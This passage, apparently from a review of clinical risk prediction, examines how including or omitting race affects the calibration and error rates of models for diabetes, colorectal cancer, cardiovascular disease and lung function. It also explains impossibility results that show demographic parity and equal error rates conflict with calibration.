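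The researchers adapted this formula to compare groups, assuming that the program prevents 58% of diabetes cases. With ethnicity in the model, the benefit to Asian participants was equivalent to preventing 55 cases of diabetes per 10,000 people. Leaving ethnicity out reduced this benefit by more than half, or 32 cases per 10,000 (95% confidence interval 16 to 49). For White participants, the benefit of the model with ethnicity was only about 7 cases per 10,000, because few of them developed diabetes.

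Adding race had less clear benefits in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (Khor, Haupt and colleagues, 2023). The study covered 4,230 patients who had surgery for colorectal cancer between 2008 and 2013, all in one Southern California health system. The models predicted whether the cancer would return within three years, so that doctors could monitor high-risk patients more intensively.

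The model without race had a calibration slope of 1.00 overall, but 1.51 among Black patients (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 1.93). It overestimated risk for low-risk Black patients and underestimated it for high-risk ones. Adding race, and letting its effect vary with cancer stage, reduced the slope for Black patients to 1.09.

The researchers then compared decisions at a predicted-risk threshold of 5%, which they set low because missing a recurrence is much worse than doing an unnecessary test. The false-negative rate is the share of patients with a recurrence whose predicted risk was below the threshold. For the model without race, this rate was 3.1% for White patients and 12.0% for Hispanic patients.

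The table below converts the published false-negative rates into approximate numbers of patients, using each group's size and recurrence rate.

| Group | Recurrences | Missed without race | Missed with race | False-positive rate without race | False-positive rate with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 214 | 7 | 17 | 69.1% | 64.1% |
| Black | 76 | 6 | 5 | 65.0% | 74.9% |
| Hispanic | 122 | 15 | 11 | 70.0% | 75.7% |
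| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 61 | 6 | 1 | 64.4% | 81.9% |

Each version missed about 34 recurrences. Adding race reduced the number missed in the three minority groups from 27 to 17 and raised it among White patients from 7 to 17. The gap between the groups with the highest and lowest false-negative rates narrowed slightly, from 8.9 to 7.6 percentage points. The gap in false-positive rates grew from 5.6 to 17.8 points, because the race-aware model predicted higher risk for the minority groups and recommended intensive monitoring for more of their members who did not need it.

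Neither version of the model had a clearly higher net benefit. Khor and colleagues report net benefit as a percentage of the maximum, which a model would reach by identifying every recurrence with no false alarms. Adding race raised net benefit from 65.7% to 67.5% for Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients and from 65.2% to 66.2% for Hispanic patients, but lowered it from 62.7% to 60.4% for White patients and from 72.5% to 70.9% for Black patients.

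Adding race could improve calibration for Black patients and still lower their net benefit, because net benefit at a 5% threshold depends only on which patients are above 5%, whereas the calibration slope depends on the whole range of predictions. Adding race put about 48 more Black patients above the threshold, and only about one of them had a recurrence.

These results are also fragile because the numbers are small. Among White patients, adding race moved about 112 people below the threshold, of whom about 10 had a recurrence. At a 5% threshold, net benefit would have been unchanged with between five and six recurrences, so a few patients account for the loss.

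The choice of model may not matter much at such a low threshold, since about three-quarters of patients were above it. For Hispanic patients, monitoring everyone intensively had a net benefit of 67.5%, higher than that of any model.

In the emergency department study by Licoppe and colleagues, adding race lowered the model's predictions for Black and Hispanic patients. The share of admitted patients that the model correctly identified fell from 54% to 43% for Black patients and from 49% to 39% for Hispanic patients. Overall accuracy stayed at 77%.

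Doctors admitted 43% of White patients, 29% of Black patients and 25% of Hispanic patients, and the other inputs did not fully account for the difference, so the model with race predicted fewer admissions for Black and Hispanic patients. It was slightly more accurate for both groups than the model without race because it also wrongly predicted admission less often. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the doctors' decisions reflected patients' needs.

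### Race-aware models can be miscalibrated too

Khor and colleagues also tried two more flexible ways of using race. They fitted one model that let the effect of every input vary by race, and then fitted a separate model to each group. Both approaches made false-negative rates more equal, with gaps of 2.6 and 1.2 percentage points. But they ranked patients less well than the simpler models (AUC 0.73 compared with 0.75), and their gaps in false-positive rates were even wider, at 18.9 and 24.1 points.

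The model with varying effects had a calibration slope of 0.58 for Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients. A slope this low is a typical sign of overfitting, where a model fits chance patterns in its training data. The group had only about 61 recurrences for estimating a full set of effects. The researchers suggest that flexible models might be worthwhile with larger groups.

To compensate for small samples, Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues gave each ethnic group its own model but also trained it on similar people from other groups. This worked about as well as adding ethnicity as a predictor. But in every version, the predictions for the minority groups were too spread out, so adding ethnicity corrected the average error without fixing the calibration slope.

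A race-aware model's predictions can also be wrong for new patients. In *Assessing racial bias in type 2 diabetes risk prediction algorithms*, Cronjé, Katsiferis and colleagues (2023) tested three older US diabetes scores on 9,987 Black and White adults from national surveys between 1999 and 2010. They compared each group's average predicted risk with national rates of new diabetes over the following eight or nine years.

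The Framingham Offspring score does not use race, and its developers built it with data from a population that was 99% White. For people surveyed in 1999–2000, it predicted that 7% of White adults and 6% of Black adults would develop diabetes within eight years. The national figures were 5% and 8%, so the ratio of expected to observed cases (E/O) was about 1.4 for White adults and 0.75 for Black adults.

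The ARIC score includes race, which raises the predicted risk for Black patients. It still overestimated risk much more for White adults, with an average E/O of 2.31 compared with 1.22 for Black adults. The E/O for White adults was about 1.9 times that for Black adults, roughly the same multiple as for the Framingham score.

The third score, the Prediabetes Risk Test, is the main one US doctors use for screening. It flagged about half of all adults, which was 9.5 times the eight-year rate of new diabetes for White adults and 5 times the rate for Black adults. These ratios exaggerate its errors because the test is also meant to find people who already have prediabetes.

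This audit is weaker evidence than the refitted models. The surveys did not follow participants over time, so the researchers could not compare each person's predicted risk with their outcome. The national rates were also adjusted for age, while the Black participants were about five or six years younger than the White participants on average. Younger people tend to have lower predicted risks, so the age difference could explain part of the apparent underestimate for Black adults relative to White adults.

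### Why the raw gap overstates the cost of omission

A large difference in event rates between groups does not mean that a race-unaware model will make equally large errors. Harris, Wang and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine*, using data on 6,940 patients from the University of Pennsylvania's health system. Within three years, 35.9% of Black patients and 20.7% of White patients had heart disease, a stroke or a related condition, a raw gap of about 15 percentage points.

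Most of that gap disappeared once the researchers adjusted for age, smoking, blood pressure, heart medication and type of drug. They report an adjusted odds ratio of only 1.12 for Black race, and estimate that removing race from the model would lower the prediction for an average Black patient by about 3 percentage points.

This figure is easy to check. A risk of 35.9% corresponds to odds of 0.359 / 0.641, or 0.56. Dividing by the odds ratio of 1.12 gives odds of 0.50 and a risk of 33.3%, which is 2.6 points lower. The published equation uses a slightly larger effect, equivalent to an odds ratio of 1.14, which gives a difference of 3.0 points. The other inputs therefore account for about 12 of the 15 points.

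Even 3 points is probably too high for a model refit without race. The calculation deletes the race term and leaves the rest of the equation unchanged, so every Black patient gets the prediction for a non-Black patient with the same inputs. Refitting would raise everyone's predictions to match the overall event rate.

Black patients made up 59% of this cohort. If their share were the same at every combination of inputs, then by the weighted-average formula, the model without race would underestimate Black patients' risk by about 41% of 3 points, or 1.2 points, and overestimate everyone else's by about 1.8 points. In the lung cancer model, by contrast, deleting race had nearly the same effect as refitting without it, because most of the training data came from White people.

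The raw difference in risk between racial groups can also understate the error from omitting race. African Americans have a higher risk of lung cancer than White Americans even though they smoke less on average. A model that includes smoking but omits race would therefore predict a lower average risk for African Americans than for White Americans, when their actual risk is higher.

The adjusted effect of race in the stimulant study is uncertain. In the full model, which also included sex and Hispanic ethnicity, the odds ratio for Black race was 1.11, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.97 to 1.27. The interval includes 1, so the data are consistent with no difference between Black patients and others with the same inputs.

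The researchers also found that predicted and observed event rates matched for Black patients, but this is not independent evidence that the model is accurate. When a logistic regression includes a term for Black race, the total number of events it predicts among Black patients automatically equals the number observed in the data used to fit it. A proper test would require new patients, preferably from another health system.

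How the researchers selected patients could also have affected the racial gap. They included only people who had a cardiovascular event within three years or who returned to the health system after that. Leaving out people who stayed well and never came back raises the event rate and would distort the comparison if Black and White patients differed in how often they returned.

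## Can clinical and social variables do the work that race did?

When Landy and colleagues removed race from their lung cancer model, the remaining inputs made up for almost none of its effect. Cardiovascular disease might be different, because doctors routinely measure many of its causes, some of which are more common in some racial groups than in others. The American Heart Association's PREVENT equations are the main test case. They leave out race but include kidney function, which the older equations lacked, and offer an optional measure of neighborhood deprivation. Researchers have since compared the equations' predictions with outcomes in several million patients.

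### What PREVENT uses instead of race

Khan, Matsushita and colleagues (2024) derived the equations in *Development and Validation of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* from 25 data sets covering 3,281,919 adults. Separate equations for women and men estimate the risk of heart attack and stroke, of heart failure, and of total cardiovascular disease, which combines them.

The full version adds three optional inputs. Hemoglobin A1c reflects average blood sugar over the past few months. The ratio of albumin to creatinine in urine can show early kidney damage. The Social Deprivation Index uses census data to score an area's disadvantage, and the calculator looks up the score by the patient's zip code. According to *Prognostic value of PREVENT, PCE, and social determinants of health*, about 80% of the people in the PREVENT data were White, and the developers had to build the version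 with the deprivation index on a smaller subset.

In Northwestern University's *New Tool Predicts Cardiovascular Disease Risk More Accurately* (2025), Sadiya Khan, who led the work, says the equations omit race because treating patients differently by race wrongly suggests that race is a biological cause of disease. Khan also argues that the equations capture the effects of racism without using race, because racism contributes to high blood pressure and diabetes, which are inputs. But Khan acknowledges the concern that omitting race could lead to underestimates of risk for people who face discrimination.

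The argument about risk factors holds to the extent that racism harms the heart through risk factors that PREVENT measures. If discrimination raises a patient's blood pressure, the higher reading raises the predicted risk. But PREVENT uses current readings, so two 50-year-olds with the same blood pressure get the same prediction even if one has had hypertension for 20 years and the other for two. Khan notes that high blood pressure and diabetes often develop at a younger age in Black Americans, so Black patients could have had these conditions for longer than other patients of the same age with the same readings.

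These equations now guide treatment in the United States. The 2025 blood pressure guideline recommends medication for adults with stage 1 hypertension (systolic pressure of 130 to 139 or diastolic of 80 to 89) if their ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, as estimated by PREVENT, is 7.5% or more. The 2026 cholesterol guideline also adopted PREVENT in place of the older race-aware equations, according to the commentary *The 2026 ACC/AHA Dyslipidemia Guideline*.

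### Calibration by racial group

The Southern California study by Au and colleagues found overestimates of risk for Asian adults and underestimates for White and Pacific Islander adults. It did not include Black or Hispanic adults.

*PREVENT Equations in Young Adults* (Gauen, Petito and colleagues, 2026) included both groups in a study of 161,202 members of the same health system aged 30 to 39. The E/O was between 0.96 and 1.07 for Asian and Pacific Islander, Hispanic and White young adults. For Black young adults it was 0.54 (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 0.65), so they had almost twice as many events as the model predicted. Events were uncommon at this age, occurring in 1.4% of Black young adults and 0.6% to 0.7% of the other groups. The sample was also selective, because three-quarters of members in their twenties and thirties lacked the necessary measurements or had values outside the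 model's permitted range.

Yan, Bacong and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, tested PREVENT on 361,778 patients at Sutter Health, a health system in Northern California. They sorted patients into ten bands of predicted risk and fitted a straight line relating observed risk to predicted risk. The slope of this line is a different measure from the log-odds calibration slope described earlier. If the line starts near zero, a slope above 1 means the model underestimates risk, and one below 1 means it overestimates it.

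| Study | Measure | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Au and colleagues, ages 30–79 | E/O | 1.18 | not studied | not studied | 0.84 |
| Gauen and colleagues, ages 30–39 | E/O | 0.96 (includes Pacific Islander) | 0.54 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| Yan and colleagues, ages 30–79 | Slope | 0.84 | 1.16 | 1.02 | 1.18 |

The Sutter results give Khan's argument some support. Black patients had more cardiovascular events than White patients (9.0% compared with 7.9%) even though they were three years younger on average. Yet the slopes for the two groups were almost the same, which suggests the model's inputs accounted for most of the difference. For heart attack and stroke alone, the slope was somewhat higher for Black patients (1.21) than for White patients (1.08).

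Results from the Veterans Health Administration are less favorable. *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT risk score* (Mathew, Khan and colleagues, 2025) tested PREVENT on 2.5 million veterans. It reported a calibration slope of 1.09 overall and described the slopes as similar across racial groups. But *Heterogeneous competing causes of death and transportability of the PREVENT equations* (Harris, Bilker and Hennessy, 2026) points out that the slope for Black veterans was 1.29. If the calibration line starts at zero, a Black veteran with a predicted risk of 10% would have an actual risk of about 13%.

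*Performance of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk in Electronic Health Record–Based Clinical Practice* (Hong, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that PREVENT modestly underestimated risk overall in Duke University's health system. According to Harris and colleagues, the underestimate was substantial for Black patients, and adding race and social factors to the model did not materially change the results. This is surprising, because refitting a model with a race term normally removes a group's average error, as it did in the stimulant study. If the gap persisted after refitting, it may partly reflect how the researchers calculated the observed rates.

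### Deaths from other causes

Patients who die of cancer or an overdose can no longer have a heart attack. Many validation studies estimate observed risk with the Kaplan–Meier method, which treats these patients as if they had left the study alive and faced the same risk as those who remained. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients die of other causes early on, and 80 of the remaining 800 later have a cardiovascular event. The true event rate is 8%, but the Kaplan–Meier estimate is 10%. A model that correctly predicted 8% would have an E/O of 0.8 and appear to underestimate risk.

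Harris and colleagues argue that this inflates observed risk most in groups with high death rates from other causes, including Black patients at Duke. They also suspect a flaw in PREVENT itself. Its equations account for deaths from other causes but group them together, so the adjustment reflects the mix of causes in the development data. The researchers expect PREVENT to underestimate risk in populations with many deaths from overdose, suicide and injury, and to overestimate it where cancer is the main other cause of death. They have not tested this directly.

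Neither problem can explain much of the gap in young adults, because few people die in their thirties. In the simple example above, nearly half of the group would have to die of other causes to produce an E/O of 0.54. Harris and colleagues also expect the error from lumping deaths together to be small in younger patients. The largest measured gap for Black adults is in this age group, so it is the hardest one to attribute to either problem.

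### Variation among Asian and Pacific Islander groups

Asian patients made up only about 3% of the PREVENT data. The Southern California study found that E/O ratios varied widely among Asian ethnic groups, with Filipino adults (1.06) and South Asian adults (1.08) near the bottom of the range and Chinese adults (1.29) closer to the top. For heart attack and stroke, the outcome that determines statin treatment, the ratio reached 1.49 for Chinese adults and 1.50 for Korean adults.

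At Sutter Health, the model again overestimated risk most for Chinese patients, with a slope of 0.73, while the slope for Asian Indian patients was 0.99. The results for Filipino patients were less consistent. The model clearly overestimated their risk at Sutter, with a slope of 0.77, but was close to correct in Southern California.

Yan and colleagues also compared Filipino and Mexican patients, whose risk factors were similar. Both groups averaged about 50 years old, with a systolic pressure of about 124 and a diabetes rate just under 20%. But 4.6% of Filipino patients had a cardiovascular event, compared with 5.5% of Mexican patients, and PREVENT was well calibrated only for the Mexican patients (slope 1.01). The match was imperfect, since more Filipino patients had prescriptions for blood pressure drugs (46%, compared with 35%), but the comparison still suggests that the model's inputs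 miss something that affects risk.

Combining racial categories can hide errors entirely. US data sets have often put Asian and Pacific Islander people in one group. If Au and colleagues had done so, the E/O would have been about 1.15, because Asian adults outnumbered Pacific Islander adults by 14 to 1. The model would have seemed to overestimate risk for the whole group, even though it underestimated risk for Pacific Islanders, who had the highest rate of cardiovascular disease after adjustment for age and sex.

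### A comparison with the older race-aware equations

PREVENT replaced the Pooled Cohort Equations, which date from 2013 and have separate versions for Black and White patients. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Comparison of the PREVENT and Pooled Cohort Equations*, applied both to 559,241 adults in Southern California who had no cardiovascular disease or diabetes and were not taking statins. Despite using race, the older equations predicted between 1.80 and 2.18 times as many heart attacks and strokes as occurred, depending on sex and racial group. PREVENT predicted between 0.85 and 1.36 times as many.

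Other health systems report similar results. At Sutter Health, the older equations overestimated risk in every racial and ethnic group, and among veterans the equations had a slope of 0.51. In the Southern California study, PREVENT, which does not use race, also ranked Black adults by risk slightly better than the older equations did. So a newer race-unaware model can be much better calibrated than an old race-aware one.

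In a study described in the American College of Cardiology's *How Well Does the PREVENT Model Predict 10-Year ASCVD Risk* (2025), PREVENT was better calibrated than the older equations at Penn but worse calibrated at Mass General Brigham and Mount Sinai.

Statin treatment during follow-up also complicates the comparison, because it can prevent events that a model predicted and so make the model appear to overestimate risk. Patient Care Online's *Pooled Cohort Equations vs PREVENT* reports on a study of nearly 194,000 adults. Among those who did not receive statins, PREVENT underestimated risk, and the older equations came closer to the observed risk. Part of the older equations' apparent overestimate may therefore be due to treatment.

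A lower average error also does not imply a smaller gap between groups. The highest E/O for the older equations was 1.2 times the lowest (2.18 / 1.80). For PREVENT it was 1.6 times the lowest (1.36 / 0.85), though that range covers both the basic and full versions. Most of the older equations' average error was common to all groups, since halving every prediction would have brought their E/O to between 0.90 and 1.09 in every group. They would still not have been good equations, because their slopes of 0.32 to 0.45 show that their predictions were badly wrong across the range of risk.

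The two sets of equations also differ in their inputs, their statistical methods and the age of their data, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of race. Isolating it would require fitting PREVENT with and without race to data from the same patients, as researchers did with the models in the previous section.

### Adding social variables

In Southern California, the full version of PREVENT lowered predictions for every group. The E/O fell from 1.18 to 0.96 for Asian adults, from 0.84 to 0.63 for White adults, and from 0.86 to 0.74 for Pacific Islander adults. The overestimate for Asian adults disappeared, but their E/O rose from 1.4 to 1.5 times that of White adults, so the relative gap widened slightly. Most patients had no recent result for either of the two extra laboratory tests, which may have affected these figures.

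When Gauen and colleagues added only the deprivation index to the basic version, the E/O for Black young adults rose from 0.54 to 0.55.

The distribution of the index helps explain this tiny change. About 38% of both Black and Hispanic young adults lived in the three most deprived tenths of areas, but the event rate was more than twice as high among Black young adults. An input with nearly the same distribution in both groups can't account for such a difference. If the index had raised predictions enough to correct them for Black patients, it would have made those for Hispanic patients far too high.

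*Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility by Subgroup* (Wright, McCoy and colleagues, 2025) found that, in a primary care population at Vanderbilt, the index lowered average scores only for patients who were not Black. This change was in the direction the index's advocates would want, but it offset only part of the disproportionate fall in Black patients' scores when PREVENT replaced the older equations. Wright and colleagues did not follow patients to see which scores were accurate.

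A larger study, *Toward a Deeper Understanding of PREVENT for 10 Year Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Risk* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), refitted PREVENT to the records of 554,675 US adults, with and without social variables. Adding them barely changed calibration in any group, and the small changes went in different directions. The researchers conclude that PREVENT is already fair across groups. Most groups were consistently calibrated, and the widest racial gap they report is between White and Asian patients. At the 95th percentile of predicted risk, 10.3% of White patients and 6.6% of Asian patients had a heart attack or stroke.

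This result fits Khan's view that clinical risk factors already capture most of the effect of social disadvantage. It would also occur if the social variables measured disadvantage poorly. Either way, the social variables did not provide the information that distinguishes White from Asian patients with high predicted risks.

### Why an area index is a weak measure of one person's circumstances

A deprivation index gives the same score to everyone in an area. Suppose poor residents of a zip code have an 8% risk of heart disease and other residents have a 4% risk. If 40% of the area's Black residents and 20% of its White residents are poor, the average risk is 5.6% for Black residents and 4.8% for White residents. The index cannot capture this difference. In their study of people who use stimulants, Harris and colleagues call this problem the ecological fallacy, the mistake of inferring one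 person's situation from a group average.

Gauen and colleagues add that zip codes are administrative areas, which may not match the communities people live in. The American Heart Association recognized this limitation when it launched PREVENT. According to MDedge, the association's priorities for future work included collecting social data on individuals rather than neighborhoods.

Data on individuals seem to help a little. Au and colleagues and Gauen and colleagues both cite an earlier study in which adding individual social factors to PREVENT and the deprivation index improved calibration for Black and White participants. Gauen and colleagues describe the improvement as modest. In the diabetes study by Coots and colleagues, the race-unaware model remained miscalibrated even when its inputs included each person's income, insurance and food security.

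In risk prediction, Britain has used deprivation alongside ethnicity rather than as a substitute for it. Wright and colleagues note that the QRISK calculator included an area measure of deprivation in 2007, and that its successor, QRISK2, added ethnicity a year later.

### A search for what race stands for in lung tests

Researchers have looked more systematically for substitutes for race in lung testing. A patient breathes out as hard as possible into a device, and the doctor compares the volume of air with the amount expected of a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. Older formulas also adjusted for race, because population studies found that Black people's lung capacity was on average 10% to 15% smaller than White people's.

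*Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations* (Shah, Diao and colleagues, 2025) investigated what this adjustment stood for. The study used data from 156,526 people in UK Biobank and 3,367 in a US health survey, none of whom had a history of smoking or lung disease. After adjustment for age and sex, Black participants' lung capacity was 871 milliliters lower than White participants' in the British data and 687 milliliters lower in the US data. The study then added other variables to see how much of each difference they explained.

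- **Height** explained 17% of the difference in the British data and 5% in the US data.
- **Sitting height**, which reflects the length of the trunk, explained another 8% and 26%.
- **Exposure to household smoke and fine particles** was associated with lower lung capacity but did not explain the racial difference, even when the researchers left out body measurements.
- **Social factors** such as income, education and immigration status explained 6% to 8% of the difference in the British data and 10% to 38% in the US data when the researchers left out body measurements. They explained very little once height and sitting height were in the model.

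In the US data, adding race to a model with age, sex and height reduced the average error for Black participants by 29.5%. Once the model also had sitting height and waist circumference, adding race reduced the error by only 0.9%. In the British data, however, adding race to that larger model still reduced the error by 40.3%.

The US figure may overstate how well the body measurements substitute for race. Shah and colleagues trained the models on British data, so the race terms may have fitted Americans poorly. Adding race to the same models increased the error for Asian participants in the US survey.

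Social variables did not always transfer well between countries either. Adding immigration status improved predictions for Black and Asian people in Britain but raised the average error for Hispanic people in the US survey from 0.38 to 0.55 liters.

These tests concern a physical measurement in healthy people, not the risk of a future event, but the study suggests why current social data may be a poor substitute for race in other models too. Shah and colleagues point out that lungs develop through childhood and adolescence, so a person's present income or air quality may be only weakly related to the conditions that affected their lung growth. Height and sitting height may already reflect some of those early conditions. Measuring the rest would require lifetime exposure records, which doctors rarely have.

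## Should every group get the same average predicted risk?

Removing race from a model does not give every racial group the same average predicted risk. Some researchers want to go further and design algorithms that produce equal results for each group, an aim that Coots and colleagues describe as sharing the benefits and burdens of algorithmic decisions equally. For predicted risks, this standard is demographic parity, which requires the same average prediction for every group. If groups have different event rates, no model can meet that standard and also be calibrated within each group.

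### Why parity conflicts with calibration

The proof takes two lines. As before, Y is the outcome (1 or 0) and ŝ is the predicted risk.

1. If a model is calibrated for a group, the event rate among members with predicted risk s is s. Averaging over all members gives E[Y | group] = E[ŝ | group], so the group's mean prediction equals its event rate.
2. Parity requires E[ŝ | A] = E[ŝ | B]. For a calibrated model, this means E[Y | A] = E[Y | B], so the two groups must have the same event rate.

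The argument makes no assumption about the inputs, the algorithm or the amount of data, so a better model can't escape it.

The earlier worked example shows the drawback. In it, 6% of the 1,200 members of group A and 16% of the 600 members of group B have the event, for an overall rate of 9.3%. The table compares three models that all predict the correct total of 168 events.

| Model | Mean prediction, A | Mean prediction, B | E/O, A | E/O, B |
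|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact risks | 6% | 16% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Race-unaware | 8.2% | 11.6% | 1.37 | 0.73 |
| Equal averages | 9.3% | 9.3% | 1.56 | 0.58 |

Giving both groups the same average predicted risk therefore makes the race-unaware model's errors worse. Choosing a different common average would not help, because A's E/O would still be 2.67 times B's, which is the ratio of B's event rate to A's. For example, an average prediction of 16% would be right for B but would give A an E/O of 2.67.

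This problem would arise even with a perfect test, which would flag 72 members of A (6%) and 96 members of B (16%). To flag 9.3% of each group, doctors would have to flag 40 healthy members of A and miss 40 sick members of B. The resulting error rates, 3.3% in A and 6.7% in B, add up to the 10-point difference in event rates. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, cite the general rule that if the same share of each group is flagged, the two error rates add up to at least the difference in event rates.

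Parity also tends to bring race back into the decision. A hospital that wants to select equal shares of each group usually needs a different threshold for each, so it has to know each patient's race. Building parity into the model during training also requires race labels, even if the finished model doesn't use race as an input. Parikh and colleagues add that such a model may have to treat similar patients from different groups differently.

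### Equal error rates run into a similar problem

Another proposal is to equalize errors instead of predictions. The best-known dispute about this concerned COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organization ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to be rated high risk as White defendants who did not. The developer replied that defendants rated high risk reoffended at similar rates in both groups.

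Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both statements could be true, and that the second made some imbalance in errors unavoidable. In the Florida data that ProPublica used, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended within two years, according to official records. The argument rests on an identity:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

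- p is the group's event rate.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who have the event.
- FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of people with the event whom the model does not flag.
- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of people without the event whom the model flags.

The identity follows from counting patients. Suppose a model has a PPV of 50% and an FNR of 20% in both groups of the worked example. Among 1,000 members of A, 60 have the event and the model flags 48 of them. Since half of the people it flags do not have the event, it also flags 48 of the 940 without it, an FPR of 5.1%. Among 1,000 members of B, 160 have the event and the model flags 128 of them, so it also flags 128 of the 840 without it. The FPR in B is 15.2%, about three times that in A, even though both groups have the same PPV and FNR.

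The two groups cannot have the same PPV, false-positive rate and false-negative rate here. Lowering B's false-positive rate to 5.1% while keeping its PPV at 50% would mean missing 73% of B's events. Both groups could instead have a false-negative rate of 20% and a false-positive rate of 10%, but then 34% of flagged people in A and 60% in B would have the event, so a doctor would have reason to take a flag more seriously in B. Chouldechova suggests that unequal PPVs may be the best choice in some cases, at least where a high score brings a harsher penalty.

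At a given threshold, the group with the higher event rate generally has more false positives and fewer false negatives. For criminal defendants, both differences mean more punishment. A medical flag usually brings help instead, so the same differences mean more unnecessary scans but fewer missed cancers.

The identity concerns PPV, which is different from calibration. PPV is the average risk of everyone above the threshold, and one group's members may lie further above it than another's. A calibrated model can therefore have different PPVs across groups, and Parikh and colleagues note that it can sometimes have equal error rates at a chosen threshold.

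Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a result about the scores themselves, which applies without any threshold. They considered three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- People who have the event get the same average score in every group.
- People who do not have the event get the same average score in every group.

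They proved that all three can hold at once only if the groups have equal event rates or prediction is perfect, with a score of 1 for everyone who has the event and 0 for everyone else.

To see why, let y be the average score of people with the event and x the average score of people without it. In a calibrated model, a group's mean score equals its event rate p, so p·y + (1 − p)·x = p, which rearranges to x / (1 − y) = p / (1 − p). If x and y are the same in both groups, p / (1 − p) is too, so the groups have the same event rate. The only exception is y = 1, where x must be 0 and prediction is perfect.

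In the worked example, suppose a model gave every patient their exact risk. Members of B who do not have the event would have an average score of 15.6%, about twice the 7.3% average for members of A who do have it. The averages can look this odd even when every score is correct, because most members of B with high scores stay well. A patient with a 20% risk still has an 80% chance of not having the event.

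Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that if the three conditions nearly hold, then either the event rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Clinical risk models are far from perfect, so when event rates differ substantially between groups, a model cannot come close to meeting all three conditions. The same is true of scores that doctors assign by judgment. The theorem does not determine which condition to give up, and the researchers do not recommend one.

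### Who gains and who loses in lung cancer screening

Coots and colleagues show how equalizing average predicted risk across groups would affect real decisions, using a race-aware lung cancer model and participants in the National Lung Screening Trial. The recommended threshold for a CT scan is a 2% risk, the level at which the scan's expected benefits are supposed to equal its drawbacks, which include false alarms and complications from biopsies and surgery.

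The table gives the share of each group above 2% and the share of cancers that this threshold misses. It also gives the thresholds that would select 62% of every group and those that would miss about 15% of cancers in every group.

| Group | Selected at 2% | Threshold to select 62% | Cancers missed at 2% | Threshold to miss about 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 62% | 2% | 13% | 2.1% |
| Black | 74% | about 2.6% | 10% | 2.3% |
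| Hispanic | 36% | 1.2% | 44% | 1.1% |
| Asian | 35% | 1.2% | 28% | 1.3% |

Equal selection would leave White people's screening unchanged. Black people with risks between 2% and 2.6%, about 12% of the Black participants, would lose a scan they could expect to benefit from. About a quarter of Hispanic and Asian participants would gain a scan, but their risks are between 1.2% and 2%, so they could expect it to do more harm than good.

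The thresholds also imply that finding a cancer is worth more in some groups than in others. A 2% threshold means accepting up to 49 scans of people without cancer to find one cancer. At 1.2% the figure is 82, and at 2.6% it is 37. Equal selection would therefore value finding a cancer in a Black person less than half as much as finding one in an Asian or Hispanic person, which is hard to defend as fair.

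The case for equalizing miss rates is stronger, because a 44% miss rate among Hispanic people looks alarming. The rate is high because more of their cancers occur in people with low predicted risks, where screening is inefficient for anyone. Lowering their threshold to 1.1% would find many of those cancers, but it would also mean scanning many low-risk people, nearly all of whom do not have cancer. Some Black people with risks between 2% and 2.3% would lose their scans, and some of their cancers would go undetected.

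In diabetes screening, parity has the opposite effect on Asian patients. A 1.5% risk threshold selects 85% of the whole population for screening. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues calculated that screening 85% of each group instead would lower the threshold to about 1% for White patients and raise it to about 2.5% for Asian patients. Many Asian patients would then miss a useful blood test. Equalizing missed cases would have almost the same effect, with thresholds of 0.9% and 2.5%. Parity moves screening away from whichever group has the higher risk, so it does not consistently favor minority groups.

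Chohlas-Wood and colleagues call the underlying difficulty the problem of infra-marginality. A group's selection and error rates depend on everyone in it, including people far from the threshold, for whom the decision is clear. But whether the threshold is right depends on the people close to it, and we can learn little about them from the group's overall rates.

These examples assume that the predicted risks are accurate in each group and that a scan or blood test has the same benefits and drawbacks for people at the same risk. If early detection helped one group less, perhaps because its members had trouble getting treatment, a single threshold would not be best for everyone. Even then, the right thresholds would depend on the size of the benefit, and they would select equal shares of each group only by coincidence. People near a threshold also have little to gain or lose from being tested,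 so the harm per person is often modest.

### What happened when researchers trained models for parity

Developers can also push a model toward parity during training. Training normally minimizes a loss L, which measures how far the predictions are from the outcomes. A parity penalty adds a term, so training minimizes L + λR, where R measures how much the groups' predictions differ and λ sets how much that difference counts. Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary training, and raising it makes the groups' predictions more alike but less accurate.

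Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) ran a large early test of this approach in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*. They used records from 198,644 patients at Stanford's hospitals, about 8.1 million in a US insurance database and 26,170 in a Boston intensive care unit. They trained neural networks to predict outcomes such as death in the hospital, a long stay, or readmission within 30 days. They tested penalties for unequal predictions and for unequal errors across 25 combinations of database, outcome and attribute (race and ethnicity, sex, or age).

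Penalties for unequal errors almost always made the models worse for every group. Penalties for unequal average predictions had milder and more varied effects, sometimes barely changing performance and sometimes improving it for one or more groups. For example, when the researchers penalized racial differences in predicted readmission at Stanford, the AUC for Black patients rose from 0.66 to 0.69.

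That gain is somewhat uncertain because it was measured on roughly 45 readmissions. The Stanford data contained 7,813 Black patients, of whom about 450 were readmitted, and the researchers tested the models on a random tenth of all patients.

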